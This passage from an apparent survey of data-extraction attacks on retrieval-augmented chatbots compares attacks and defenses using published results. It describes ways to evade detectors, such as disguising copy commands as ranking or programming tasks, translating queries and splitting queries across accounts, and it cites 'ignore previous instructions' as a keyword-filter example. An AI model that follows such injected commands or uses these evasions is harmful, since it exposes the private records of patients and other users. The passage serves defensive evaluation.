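Liu and colleagues also tested three defenses from earlier sections against an attacker with seven queries: an instruction to summarize, an instruction not to reveal the documents, and a similarity threshold of 0.5 on retrieval. The attacker tried to extract facts from 80 documents that users could ask about but not quote. The table shows the percentage of hidden facts the attacker recovered and the change in a 100-point score for whether ordinary answers contain the right information.

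| Defense | Hidden facts, Qwen3-8B | Hidden facts, Phi-4-14B | Answer score, Qwen3-8B | Answer score, Phi-4-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5 | 40.8 | – | – |
| Instruction to summarize | 40.8 | 45.4 | −3.4 | −4.9 |
| Prohibition | 43.8 | 39.6 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Similarity threshold | 32.5 | 32.1 | −11.5 | −13.3 |

Neither instruction clearly changed the number of facts recovered. In a companion experiment, the instruction to summarize reduced long copying by 36 percentage points on Qwen3-8B and 29 on Phi-4-14B, so it changed the wording of the leak much more than its content. The threshold reduced fact recovery by about nine or ten points, but it lowered the answer score by slightly more. It withheld relevant documents from both attackers and ordinary users.

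### What defense papers measure

Few studies would have revealed this gap between copied words and recovered facts. Liu and colleagues had 32 annotators classify 118 papers on RAG defenses by what each one mainly measured. Only 21 of them (17.8%) mainly measured whether protected content gets out, though some of the others address different threats, such as false documents planted in the store, and wouldn't be expected to measure leaks.

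Seven of those 21 papers deal with channels other than the chatbot's answers, such as stored embeddings from which text can be reconstructed. The other 14 examine what a user receives. Eight look for copied or closely paraphrased wording, and six look for personal identifiers such as names and phone numbers. In five of the 14, an adaptive attacker recovered protected information despite the defense.

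Only 11 of the 118 papers test an attacker who can send several queries and adapt them to the responses, and 51 allow the attacker a single query. The test data are often harmless too. The public question set Natural Questions is used in 35 papers, the Enron emails in 12 and HealthCareMagic in six. The improvements in protection that 108 of the papers report are therefore weak evidence that the defenses work. Even the eight-word guard would have earned a perfect score if it had been tested with one query and judged by the number of copied words.

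### Searching answers for personal details

An operator mainly worried about personal details can search answers for them directly. A pattern filter looks for strings with a fixed format, such as email addresses, phone numbers and identification numbers, whether the rest of the answer is a copy, a paraphrase or a translation.

In *Where Privacy Risk Lives in English-Source Multilingual RAG*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) tested such a filter on 100 invented English documents, including work emails, medical notes and support tickets. Each document contained one personal detail. The attacker already knew something that identified the document, such as a project name, and asked for the detail in three ways in each of five languages. Qwen2.5-7B translated the queries from English and wrote the answers.

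In 60 of the documents, the detail had a fixed format (an email address, a phone number or a nine-digit identifier), and the filter let none through in any language. In the other 40, the detail was a name or a postal address in ordinary prose, and the filter had no pattern for either. The table shows how many of those 40 documents leaked in response to at least one of the three queries.

| Query language | Pattern filter only | Pattern filter and input judge |
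|---|---|---|
| English | 87.5% | 0% |
| German | 77.5% | 0% |
| Arabic | 75.0% | 7.5% |
| Chinese | 62.5% | 0% |
| Swahili | 42.5% | 17.5% |

With only the pattern filter in place, English queries leaked the most, although other languages are commonly expected to make a system easier to attack. This is partly because the translated queries found the right document less often. The translator had also garbled more than a quarter of the identifying names. The true leak in other languages may be somewhat higher than measured, since a name the model wrote in Arabic script wouldn't have counted as a leak.

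The input judge in the last column is a language model that reads each query before retrieval and blocks it if it looks like an extraction attempt. Li and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B again, with instructions and examples only in English. The judge blocked every English query but only 76.7% of the Swahili ones. Giving it instructions in the language of the query didn't help with Swahili, and neither did translating the queries back into English.

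Li and colleagues suggest that translation removed some of the words that revealed a query's purpose. The judge received only the query, so it let some translated queries through, while the answering model also had the document and could still infer what the attacker wanted. In a small follow-up, they gave the judge the right document as well, and it blocked 15 of 17 queries that a judge without the document had passed. But in a real system, the retriever would first have to find that document.

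The Arabic leaks come from three documents and the Swahili leaks from seven, and all the queries were machine translations, so the percentages may not hold for queries written by native speakers. The percentages may also be specific to Qwen. A Mistral model with the same English instructions blocked 1,498 of the 1,500 queries. But Li and colleagues didn't test either judge on ordinary questions, and a judge that blocks almost everything would do just as well in their test.

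### Comparing meaning instead of words

The filter could instead compare meanings. It could embed the answer and each passage and block the answer if its embedding is too close to a passage's, or use a second model to check whether the answer reveals what a passage says. Either method should detect the paraphrase of Dana's note.

Some evidence supports this idea. When Liu and colleagues asked for detailed paraphrases of a document, the paraphrases had an average cosine similarity to their source of 0.79 on Qwen3-8B and 0.88 on Phi-4-14B, far above their similarity to unrelated documents. Embeddings can therefore identify the document a paraphrase came from. They are less reliable for translations. *Black-Box Skill Stealing Attack from Proprietary LLM Agents* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), a study of hidden instruction files for AI agents, found that translated copies had a similarity of only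 about 0.3 to 0.4, although a judge model rated nearly all of the content as leaked. A better multilingual embedding model or a judge model might detect translations more reliably.

The harder problem is where to set the limit. A RAG system exists to give answers that agree with its documents, and researchers who measure utility often score exactly that, as Zhang and colleagues do with faithfulness. High similarity in meaning is therefore a sign of a good answer as well as of a theft. For a limit $\tau$ on a similarity score $s$ to work, it has to satisfy

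$$\max_{\text{honest answers}} s(y, p) \;<\; \tau \;<\; \min_{\text{stolen answers}} s(y, p)$$

Dana's note shows why there may be no such $\tau$. The note contains six facts: her name, her illness, the lithium, the month she started it, the shaking hands, and the ibuprofen for pain. Suppose a user asks whether ibuprofen can cause trouble for people on lithium, and the chatbot answers, "One patient on lithium developed shaking hands after taking ibuprofen for pain." This answer is useful and fairly harmless, and it conveys three of the six facts. If someone who knows Dana asks about her and the chatbot answers, "Yes, Dana has bipolar disorder," it conveys only two facts but does far more damage. A filter that measures how much of the note's meaning an answer conveys would block the useful answer before the harmful one.

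Limiting how much of a passage an answer can cover makes more sense when passages are long. If each passage is a full page of a technical manual, answering a legitimate question usually takes only a sentence or two of it, so an answer that paraphrases the whole page is suspicious. The limit would slow down bulk copying, but an attacker could ask about each part of the page separately and get answers as short as those to legitimate questions. It would also do little to protect short passages, such as medical dialogues or encyclopedia entries, because a good answer may need most of the passage.

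A filter has a clear limit to enforce only if the operator can list the facts that no user should receive. A medical chatbot never needs to print a patient's name, so a filter could block every name in its records, in any wording and any language the filter can handle. Such a filter would have caught the names and addresses in ordinary prose that the pattern filter missed. But if no honest user needs a fact, the operator can delete it from the store, as SAGE tries to do, so that no filter has to recognize it. Some users need the remaining facts, and for those a filter has the same problem as a summarizer.

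## Rewriting or rejecting the query before retrieval

An operator can act on the query before retrieval, whereas an output filter acts only after the retriever has fetched the private passages and the model has read them. The operator can paraphrase every query, or strip out suspicious instructions and pass on the rest. The strictest option is to refuse a suspicious query outright, so that the retriever never runs.

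Suppose an attacker asks the medical chatbot whether ibuprofen can cause shaking in people on lithium, then adds a command to print the retrieved text. An ordinary patient asks, "Can I get a repeat prescription for lithium without another blood test?"

| Defense | Effect on the attack query | Effect on the ordinary question |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Rewords the question and probably the command too | Keeps the meaning, but may lose a detail such as the blood test |
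| Strip | Removes the command, so the attacker gets a normal answer about lithium | Changes nothing, unless the software mistakes part of the question for a command |
| Refuse | Returns no passages and no answer | Changes nothing, unless the software flags the question by mistake, for example because it contains the word "repeat" |

### Paraphrasing every query

Paraphrasing changes the wording of a query but keeps its meaning, so it should work against attacks that depend on an exact string, such as DGEA's optimized gibberish. But a copy command works through its meaning, so a faithful paraphrase of "print the documents" is still a request for the documents.

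*ALDEN* tests this defense. Its attack adds a copy command to a fluent question on a likely topic. To find such topics, it collects keywords from each answer, groups them by meaning, and uses the size of each group to estimate how much of the knowledge base covers that topic. It gradually reduces the weight of topics it has visited often and picks further topics that lie far apart on the embedding map. With 250 untargeted queries against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, it recovered 594 distinct pieces of text from the medical data, compared with 419 for the *Pirates of the RAG* attack. Knowing the true distribution of topics would have improved the attack only slightly.

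The defense used Llama 2 13B to write five paraphrases of each attack query, then retrieved three passages for each paraphrase. Leakage remained high in both the targeted and untargeted attacks, though the paper shows these results only in charts. Paraphrasing may have helped the attacker, since five paraphrases can retrieve up to 15 passages instead of the original query's three. It is unclear from the paper whether the leaks from all five were pooled.

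*RAG-CT* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a comparison of several defenses on the medical data, where a query counted as successful if it leaked at least one personal detail. Rephrasing the query reduced RAG-Thief's success rate from 72% to 43% but barely affected Zeng's attack (75% to 71%), and the *Pirates of the RAG* attack rose from 93% to 100%. Paraphrasing helps somewhat when the new wording happens to weaken the command, but an operator can't count on that.

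### Stripping the command but keeping the bait

An operator can tell the rewriter to remove hostile instructions as well as clarify the question. This addresses the command part of an attack query, but the information part still goes to the retriever, where it may work better without the command.

A rough model shows why. Suppose the embedding of an attack query is a weighted average of the bait's embedding $b_i$ and the embedding $c$ of a command that every query shares:

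$$e_i = (1-w)\,b_i + w\,c$$

The shared command cancels out when one query is subtracted from another, so the distance between two queries is

$$\lVert e_1 - e_2 \rVert = (1-w)\,\lVert b_1 - b_2 \rVert$$

If the command has 60% of the weight ($w = 0.6$), two queries are only 40% as far apart as their baits would be alone. Stripping the command sets $w$ to zero and restores the full distance, so the queries retrieve more varied passages. Real embedding models don't average this neatly, but this approximation is consistent with the 2024 finding that long commands made queries too similar.

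Zhang and colleagues added a defense to their test system that strips commands from queries and filters the answers. With DeepSeek-V3 as the answering model, they ran GEN-PIDE, an attack that adds a copy command to simple questions about people, places and technical terms. Averaged over four datasets, the attack copied 40.5% of the possible passages without the defense and less than 0.1% with it. But the defense didn't reduce retrieval. The queries reached 56% of the possible passages with it and 54% without it. The undefended figures average three versions of the system, so the small rise may not be a real effect.

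The reach of the *Pirates of the RAG* attack fell from 65% to 56%. The attack chooses each query using the text it has already extracted, so it has less text to use when the answers no longer contain copied passages.

#### When rewriting helps the attacker

*Connect the Dots* tested a rewriter that clarifies the user's intent and removes any hostile intent. Both the retriever and the answering model then work from the rewritten query. A separate test used multi-query retrieval, in which a language model writes three versions of the query. The software then merges the results, favoring passages that rank high for several versions. Multi-query retrieval is meant to improve search rather than security, but it also changes which passages an attacker can reach.

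The table shows coverage after 1,000 queries, as a percentage of the knowledge base, averaged over four knowledge bases with Llama 3.1 8B as the answering model.

| Attack | Original query | Rewritten query | Three versions of the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAG-Thief | 15.2 | 57.9 | 40.8 |
| IKEA | 46.6 | 46.7 | 46.1 |
| RAGCrawler | 69.0 | 74.1 | 69.5 |

Neither rewriting nor rejecting queries noticeably reduced coverage for any attack. On one medical collection, rewriting raised RAGCrawler's coverage from 79.7% to 85.4%, slightly above its best result in the main experiment, 84.4%. On the patient dialogues, rewriting lowered coverage from 80.7% to 76.7%, so it doesn't consistently help the attacker.

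Query rewriting almost quadrupled RAG-Thief's coverage. The attack's queries end in an insistent copy command. The rewriter removes it, so the query looks like a normal question and the model is less likely to refuse it. Fewer refusals raise the measured coverage because the experiment counts a refusal as reaching nothing.

A document counts as covered here if the retriever fetched it for a query that the system answered, even if the attacker never obtained a copy. After rewriting, RAG-Thief probably received mostly ordinary answers, but those answers conveyed more of the store. The average similarity in meaning between each document and the closest answer rose from 0.42 to 0.54. The rewriter removed the obstacle that had kept this attack from collecting facts.

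These coverage figures come from small stores of 1,000 documents each. The retriever returned ten documents per query, so a perfect attacker could have retrieved everything in 100 queries.

#### Rewriting for search only

A rewriter can't remove a command if the answering model still receives the original message. In the system of Zhang and colleagues, the search rewriter expands the query into several variants for the retriever, but the model still receives the user's original message along with the retrieved passages.

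Adding this rewriter to a system with a reranker had little effect on copying. Averaged over six models, the share of possible passages copied went from 6.2% to 6.4% on scientific abstracts, from 10.6% to 11.4% on medical texts and from 20.1% to 17.6% on financial ones. Reach rose from 51.7% to 69.4% on the medical texts and from 84.0% to 89.3% on the financial ones, but fell slightly on the scientific abstracts.

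The rewriter also made answers less faithful to the documents. The average faithfulness score fell from 75 to 64 on the scientific abstracts, from 65 to 56 on the medical texts and from 73 to 71 on the financial ones. One likely reason is that the rewriter included a query from an opposing perspective, which could bring in passages that don't answer the user's question. A simpler rewriter might do less damage, but it could still make answers worse for legitimate users.

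### Keyword lists and intent classifiers

The simplest way to flag a query is to search it for words such as "verbatim" or "ignore previous instructions". This takes almost no computation and works well against a fixed, familiar command. In tests by Lyu and colleagues, rule-based filtering cut the success rate of Zeng's attack from 75% to 3%, but cut RAG-Thief's only from 72% to 45%. An attacker can evade the filter by using a synonym or another language, and every word the operator adds to the list blocks more innocent questions. Adding "repeat", for example, would block a question about a repeat prescription.

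A language model can judge the intent of a query instead of matching words. Query Block, a defense in the benchmark by Qi and colleagues, asks a model with no special training whether each query is an extraction attempt, and stops before retrieval if the answer is yes. It stopped most queries from five of the six attacks. The exception was IKEA, whose queries contain no copy command for the classifier to detect.

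Those five attacks all use the same command, so the classifier mainly had to detect one explicit request to reproduce text. This doesn't show that it would detect a different request.

#### A detector that can also repair the query

In Zhang and colleagues' defended system, the detector combines flagging with stripping. It uses GPT-4.1-mini to classify each query as *safe*, *unsafe* or *unknown*. Safe queries pass unchanged. The detector removes the hostile instruction from unsafe queries and keeps the question. Unknown queries go through fixed rules that delete common phrases for overriding instructions. An output filter then blocks any answer whose ROUGE-L F1 score against the retrieved text is above 0.5.

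The detector alone stopped most existing attacks. Zhang and colleagues then replaced the commands with two disguised ones, which present the copying as a ranking task and a programming task, so neither contains the usual signs of theft. The table shows the percentage of possible passages that each attack extracted from a store of financial texts, with DeepSeek-V3 as the answering model.

| Source of the bait | Original command, no defense | Original command, detector | Ranking disguise, detector | Programming disguise, detector | Programming disguise, detector and output filter |
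|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng's attack | 7.3 | 0.6 | 50.9 | 59.0 | 25.9 |
| GEN-PIDE | 57.5 | 0.2 | 47.8 | 59.6 | 26.5 |
| *Pirates of the RAG* | 48.7 | 0.2 | 51.7 | 57.9 | 26.9 |
| DGEA | 7.5 | 0.8 | 11.3 | 12.6 | 5.0 |
| IKEA with an added command | 13.6 | 0.3 | 25.3 | 52.0 | 30.0 |
| RAG-Thief | 30.3 | 2.0 | 11.5 | 23.1 | 9.0 |

With the programming disguise, Zeng's attack extracted about eight times as much through the detector as it had with its original command and no defense. DeepSeek-V3 mostly ignores the original request, so the disguise fooled the detector and also persuaded the model. GEN-PIDE's original command already worked well on this model, and the disguise simply restored its undefended result. (The paper compares GEN-PIDE's 59.6% with an undefended 7.3%, but its own table gives that lower figure for Zeng's attack.)

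IKEA's row doesn't show how the detector handles ordinary questions, because Zhang and colleagues added a copy command to IKEA to measure verbatim leakage, and the detector could detect that command.

The output filter roughly halved what remained. It may have missed the rest because F1 falls as answers get longer. If an answer copies all five retrieved 100-word passages, its F1 score against any one of them is only 0.33 (200/600).

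#### Off-the-shelf guards

Zhang and colleagues also tried two ready-made models from Meta on the same financial data. Prompt Guard 2, a classifier with 86 million parameters for detecting prompt injection, reduced GEN-PIDE from 57.5% to 0.1% and *Pirates of the RAG* from 48.7% to 12.4%. Llama Guard 3, with 8 billion parameters, left them at 56.8% and 48.7%. Llama Guard moderates harmful content, and a request to repeat financial documents isn't harmful in that sense. An operator who installs a general safety filter may therefore get no protection against extraction.

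The ranking disguise evaded both guards. With either one in place, GEN-PIDE and *Pirates of the RAG* extracted 47% to 59% of the possible passages.

An operator could instruct the detector to flag ranking and programming requests, but honest users also ask chatbots to sort documents and format lists. Refusing all such requests would make the system less useful, and an attacker could still look for another ordinary task that requires the model to reproduce its sources.

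### RAG-CT: judging a query by what it retrieves

RAG-CT, Lyu and colleagues' detector, examines the similarity scores of the retrieved passages rather than the wording of the query. It therefore acts slightly later than the other detectors, after the search but before the passages reach the model. It assumes that an honest question matches several related records about equally well, while an attack on personal data matches one record much better than the rest.

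The software takes the top $k$ similarity scores $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots \ge s_k$, converts them into shares $p_i$ that add up to 1, and computes how evenly the shares are spread:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{s_j}}, \qquad \hat{H} = -\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \log p_i$$

This is the *entropy*, which is 1 when all the passages match equally well and lower when one dominates. The *margin* is the gap between the two highest scores, rescaled to $\hat{M}$, which runs from 0 to 1. The anomaly score combines them, with weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$:

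$$A = \alpha\,(1 - \hat{H}) + \beta\,\hat{M}$$

The system refuses the query if $A$ reaches a threshold, by default 0.5.

Suppose a question about ibuprofen retrieves three conversations with similarities of 0.74, 0.71 and 0.69. Its entropy is 0.9998 and its unscaled margin is 0.03. An attack aimed at one patient might score 0.90, 0.45 and 0.40, with an entropy of 0.975 and a margin of 0.45. The two queries differ far more in margin than in entropy. Even one perfect match and two unrelated passages (scores of 1, 0 and 0) give an entropy of 0.89. If the scores are cosine similarities, as is usual with the embedding models in the experiment, the published formula depends almost entirely on the margin unless $\alpha$ is large. Lyu and colleagues don't give the weights, but they report that combining the two measures worked better than using either alone.

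#### Results against four attacks

For each attack, the table shows the percentage of 100 queries that leaked at least one personal detail from the medical data, with Llama 2 7B as the answering model. PIDE is an early attack with fixed queries, and Zhang and colleagues based GEN-PIDE on it. Erase-and-check repeatedly deletes part of the query and runs a safety filter on what is left, to catch harmful requests hidden in harmless text.

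| Defense | Zeng's attack | PIDE | RAG-Thief | *Pirates of the RAG* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 69 | 72 | 93 |
| Rephrasing | 71 | 48 | 43 | 100 |
| Summarization | 52 | 45 | 55 | 72 |
| Rule-based filter | 3 | 36 | 45 | 29 |
| Erase-and-check | 12 | 3 | 15 | 47 |
| RAG-CT | 0 | 0 | 3 | 8 |

RAG-CT did best against all four attacks. The results were similar with Qwen2-72B and ChatGPT-4, where no attack succeeded more than 6% of the time. But the *Pirates of the RAG* attack still extracted 67 distinct passages from Llama 2 with 100 queries, compared with 212 without a defense. That is a poor result for an operator who wants to protect the whole store, and not only names and phone numbers.

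None of the four attacks in *RAG-CT*'s test relies on ordinary questions alone. The test also left out *ALDEN*, even though five of *RAG-CT*'s six authors helped write that paper. *ALDEN* asks about common topics, which should match many conversations about equally well, and *RAG-CT* treats that pattern as the mark of an honest question. Random web text might also pass, since it is about equally far from everything in the store.

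The assumption can also fail for honest users. A tenant asking about a particular clause or an employee asking about a named project wants one document, and a good retriever will score it well above the rest. Lyu and colleagues plot the scores of some ordinary queries to support the assumption, but they don't report how many ordinary queries RAG-CT refuses or how it affects answer quality.

### Why most flags can be wrong

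Because attacks are rare, even a detector with a low false-positive rate (the share of ordinary queries it flags by mistake) can be wrong about most of the queries it flags. Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 queries, one of which is an attack, and the detector catches it but also flags 1% of the ordinary queries. Only one of the roughly 101 flagged queries is then an attack.

In general, if a share $\pi$ of queries are attacks, and the detector flags a share $s$ of attacks and a share $f$ of ordinary queries, the share of flags that are right is

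$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

With $\pi = 0.0001$, $s = 1$ and $f = 0.01$, just under 1% of flags are correct. For half of them to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, or one mistake in 10,000 ordinary queries. Measuring a rate that low takes tens of thousands of real questions. Zhang et al. and Lyu et al. report no false-positive rate for their detectors.

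The harm from false flags depends on what the operator does with flagged queries. If the system refuses them, 1% of ordinary questions go unanswered, which may be tolerable for a shopping assistant but not for a medical one. Closing an account after a single flag would punish about 100 honest users for every attacker. Stripping does less harm, because a patient whose question is wrongly flagged may still get an answer if the cleaned query keeps the main point.

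A real attack is easier to notice than the example suggests, because extraction takes hundreds of queries. If an attacker sends 1,000 of 100,000 queries, and the detector catches them all but also flags 1% of the rest, about half of its 1,990 flags are correct. The correct flags also come from one account, while the false ones are spread over many.

### Judging whole sessions

An operator can take advantage of this by counting flags per account. Suppose it suspends an account after three flags within ten queries. With a 1% false-positive rate, an ordinary user has about a 1 in 9,000 chance of being suspended over ten queries, if the mistakes are independent. They may not be, since a user who often asks for exact quotations could trigger the detector repeatedly. An attacker who uses an obvious copy command would probably be suspended after three or four queries.

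Counting flags per account doesn't help if the detector seldom flags the attack. In *Connect the Dots*, a language model that looked for malicious intent flagged only 1.07% of RAGCrawler's queries, or about 11 in 1,000. If the detector also flagged 1% of honest queries, an honest user who sent 1,000 would collect about 10 flags, and the two accounts would look the same.

The paper therefore proposes examining how an account's queries relate to one another. It points to *query provenance analysis*, a method that has been used against other multi-query attacks, and argues that the sequence of queries reveals an extraction attack better than any single query does. This is plausible because a patient usually asks a few questions about one condition, while an attacker works through the whole subject. The operator can also see what each query retrieves, so it could count how many different passages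 an account has reached. The paper suggests session analysis but doesn't test it.

A session monitor would also have a base-rate problem, because some legitimate users, such as a medical student revising for an exam or a company's support agent answering customers all day, would work through many topics too. To set a sensible limit, an operator would need records of how its heaviest legitimate users behave.

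#### Rate limits and extra accounts

An operator can limit the number of queries without having to recognize an attack. *Connect the Dots* didn't test a limit, but its experiments can be used to estimate how long one would delay extraction. On a store of 1,000 patient dialogues, RAGCrawler needed 209 queries to reach half of the documents and 2,434 to reach 90%. The table shows how long this would take at a limit of 50 queries per account per day.

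| Coverage | Queries needed | Days with one account | Days with ten accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 209 | 5 | 1 |
| 70% | 568 | 12 | 2 |
| 90% | 2,434 | 49 | 5 |

A single account would need seven weeks to reach 90%, which gives the operator time to notice, but ten accounts would need five days. Dividing the work shouldn't make the attack less efficient, because the attacker's computer stores RAGCrawler's map of what it has found. RAGCrawler can send each query from any account and combine the answers.

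Spreading queries across accounts also weakens session monitoring. With 50 accounts, each would send about 49 of the 2,434 queries, and no single session would cover much of the store. The operator could try to link the accounts through payment details, network addresses or similar timing. It could also make accounts harder to obtain, for example by requiring a verified phone number or a paid subscription. The operator of a public chatbot that doesn't require a login has far fewer of these options.

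Charging for queries is unlikely to deter a determined attacker. At $20 per 1,000 requests, the price the paper quotes for a Google search service, 2,434 queries would cost about $49. The attacker's own language model cost 33 to 53 cents for a run of 1,000 queries.

An operator can also retrieve fewer documents per query, so that each query reaches less of the collection. On a collection of COVID-19 papers, RAGCrawler covered over 60% in 1,000 queries when the retriever returned 20 documents per query, but only about 28% when it returned five. Retrieving fewer documents would also give legitimate users answers based on fewer sources, and the experiment didn't measure how much worse those answers would be.

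## Extraction through ordinary questions

An attacker can also ask ordinary questions and keep the answers, as IKEA does. *Silent Leaks* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) tested IKEA on a system that combines several defenses, so its experiments are the main evidence on how well such a combination works.

### How the attack chooses its questions

The attack starts from the chatbot's general subject, which is usually public. A language model lists varied keywords related to that subject and writes a broad question around each one. In one published example, the question is how genetic disorders show up in people and how to diagnose and manage them.

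A fixed list of such questions would waste queries on subjects the knowledge base doesn't cover or the attacker has already seen. Two search mechanisms reduce this waste. *Experience reflection* makes the attack less likely to pick keywords close to those that led to a refusal or an off-topic answer. *Trust region directed mutation* looks for a new keyword that is related to the last useful answer but as different as possible from the question that produced it. When the questions or answers start to repeat, the attack goes back to its keyword list.

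Suppose a question about joint pain produces an answer that mentions steroid tablets weakening a patient's bones. The attack might choose "osteoporosis" as its next keyword, a subject that the knowledge base seems to cover but the first question didn't ask about. If a question about organ donation law gets the reply "I don't know", the attack avoids similar subjects.

### The defended system

In the main experiment, Llama 3.1 8B answered each question from four passages. The system prompt told it to use only those passages and to say so if it didn't know the answer. Wang and colleagues then added three input defenses: an intent detector, a keyword filter, and a defensive instruction with worked examples. The instruction tells the answering model to use only the relevant parts of the passages and to ignore malicious commands.

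In separate runs, they used an output filter that withheld any answer whose ROUGE-L score against a retrieved passage reached 0.5.

They counted a passage as extracted if the retriever fetched it for a question that the system answered. Extraction efficiency is the number of extracted passages divided by the number that the retriever could have returned, and the attack success rate is the share of queries that the system answered at all. Neither metric measures how much of a passage reached the attacker.

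The table shows the results of 256 queries on the HealthCareMagic dialogues.

| Attack | Efficiency, no defense | Efficiency, input defenses | Efficiency, output filter | Success, no defense | Success, input defenses | Success, output filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAG-Thief | 0.29 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.59 |
| DGEA | 0.41 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.05 |
| IKEA | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

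The input defenses stopped RAG-Thief and DGEA completely but had no visible effect on IKEA. The system left 8% of IKEA's questions unanswered with or without these defenses, so the passages probably didn't contain the answers. Small differences in the table mean little. For example, RAG-Thief seems to do better with the output filter than without it, probably by chance.

On the other two datasets, the input defenses lowered IKEA's efficiency from 0.67 to 0.65 (questions about the Harry Potter novels) and from 0.61 to 0.56 (a Pokémon encyclopedia). The success rate on the Pokémon data fell from 0.69 to 0.59, so the defenses may have blocked a few questions. DeepSeek-V3 gave similar results. Both models are now old, but the attack would probably still work on newer ones, because it needs a model that answers questions accurately from its documents, and newer models should do that better.

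The other two attacks scored zero partly because they use familiar commands. Zhang and colleagues found that a copy command can also get past an intent detector if the attacker rewords it, for example by disguising it as a ranking or programming task.

#### Why each layer lets it through

The test of the intent detector was fair, because its instructions included a warning that an attacker might ask indirectly for detailed information. But like a distance threshold, it can't distinguish an attacker from a worried parent who asks the same question.

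The keyword filter fails because the questions contain none of the words on its list. The defensive instruction, if it has any effect, helps the attacker. It tells the model to answer from the relevant parts of the passages, which are the parts the attacker wants.

The output filter compares the answer with one passage at a time, but the model combines material from four. A typical answer to a broad question lists a few facts from each passage, so it doesn't follow any one passage closely.

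The attack's success still depends on how the questions are worded. In shorter runs with DeepSeek-V3, Wang and colleagues replaced the natural questions with a fixed template that demanded all detailed information about each keyword. The success rate fell from 0.99 to 0.53 on the medical data and from 0.94 to 0.16 on the Harry Potter data. It is unclear whether a detector or the answering model refused these requests. Either way, an attacker can avoid the refusals by asking politely about one aspect of a subject.

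#### How much the search mechanisms add

Most of IKEA's efficiency comes from its varied keywords. In runs of 128 queries on the medical data with the input defenses in place, choosing keywords at random gave an efficiency of 0.73. Adding either search mechanism alone raised this to 0.87 or 0.88, and adding both raised it to 0.92. A language model that wrote questions without further optimization reached 0.45 in a run of 256 queries. This comparison is rough because new passages get harder to find as the attack goes on, which puts the longer run at a disadvantage.

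The attacker doesn't need to know the subject in advance either. Wang and colleagues' attack sent a few general questions to the chatbot and to a model without documents, then inferred the subject from how the answers differed. Starting from this guess, the attack reached an efficiency of 0.83 on the medical data, compared with 0.88 when the attacker knew the subject. *Connect the Dots* describes a simpler method, in which the attacker asks one harmless question and has a language model condense the answer into a topic.

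### How much of the store the attack reached

Wang and colleagues write that IKEA extracts over 91% of text chunks. This figure is the efficiency in one of their test systems, not the share of the knowledge base extracted. With 256 queries and four passages per query, any attack could retrieve at most 1,024 passages. The table converts the efficiencies under the input defenses into coverage.

| Knowledge base | Passages in store | Efficiency | Distinct passages reached | Share of store |
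|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthCareMagic | 112,000 | 0.88 | 901 | 0.8% |
| Harry Potter | 26,000 | 0.65 | 666 | 2.6% |
| Pokémon | 1,270 | 0.56 | 573 | 45% |

Efficiency is therefore highest where coverage is lowest. Retrieving every medical dialogue would take at least 28,000 questions, even if no passage came up twice.

In the Pokémon experiment, IKEA's questions still covered the store better than chance. The system answered about 151 questions, which retrieved 604 passages, counting repeats. Drawing 604 passages at random from the store of 1,270, with repeats allowed, would produce about 480 different ones. IKEA retrieved 573.

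Qi and colleagues, who also ran IKEA without a copy command, found that it retrieved much less. Three of their four datasets are the ones Wang and colleagues used. With no defense in place, the attack's retrieval efficiency averaged 24.5% across all four. The average for the three shared datasets could therefore be at most 33%, even if the attack retrieved nothing from the fourth, the Enron emails. The corresponding average in *Silent Leaks* is 72%.

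Qi and colleagues explain that different keywords can still lead to similar questions, which may be true in their implementation but doesn't explain why the original did so much better. The reranker is an unlikely cause, since Wang and colleagues measured almost the same efficiency without it (0.89) as with it (0.87). The difference may come from how each team generated the questions or set up the retriever. Until someone explains the difference, 0.88 is better read as the attack's result in a favorable setup than as what an operator should expect.

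### What the answers contained

An attacker can get the system to retrieve a passage without learning what it says. The answers had an average ROUGE-L overlap of only 0.27 with the retrieved medical passages. Their average similarity in meaning to those passages, measured with embeddings, was 0.69 with the input defenses and 0.71 without them.

These similarity scores look less impressive when compared with those of a system that has no knowledge base. Wang and colleagues sent the same 256 questions to Llama without any documents and compared its answers with the passages the RAG system retrieved.

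| Knowledge base | Similarity without retrieval | Similarity with retrieval | Word overlap without retrieval | Word overlap with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthCareMagic | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| Harry Potter | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Pokémon | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.13 | 0.27 |

A model that had never seen the medical dialogues scored 0.58, because any sensible answer about joint pain resembles a patient's conversation about joint pain. Only the rise from 0.58 to 0.71 can be evidence of leakage. The attacker also can't easily tell which parts of an answer came from the documents and which came from the model's own knowledge. *Fine-Grained Privacy Extraction from Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems by Exploiting Knowledge Asymmetry* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that privacy attacks often fail to separate the two.

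However, an attack can extract many facts while raising similarity only slightly. Wang and colleagues also gave DeepSeek-V3 the collected answers as reference text and asked it questions about the original material. The table compares its scores with those it got using text that DGEA copied from an undefended system. The top row comes from attacks that the input defenses blocked completely, so it should show how the model scores with no stolen text. For open questions, the score is ROUGE-L against a reference answer.

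| Reference text | Medical, multiple choice | Harry Potter, multiple choice | Pokémon, multiple choice | Medical, open | Harry Potter, open | Pokémon, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| IKEA's answers | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| DGEA's copies | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

On the Pokémon data, retrieval raised the similarity score by only 0.08, the smallest rise of the three. Yet the answers raised multiple-choice accuracy from 0.17 to 0.92.

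For multiple-choice questions, the paraphrased answers were almost as useful as copies. They were much less useful for open questions about Harry Potter and Pokémon, where the attacker needs the exact detail and can't recognize it in a list of options. Part of that gap may come from ROUGE-L, which gives higher scores to answers that keep the original wording.

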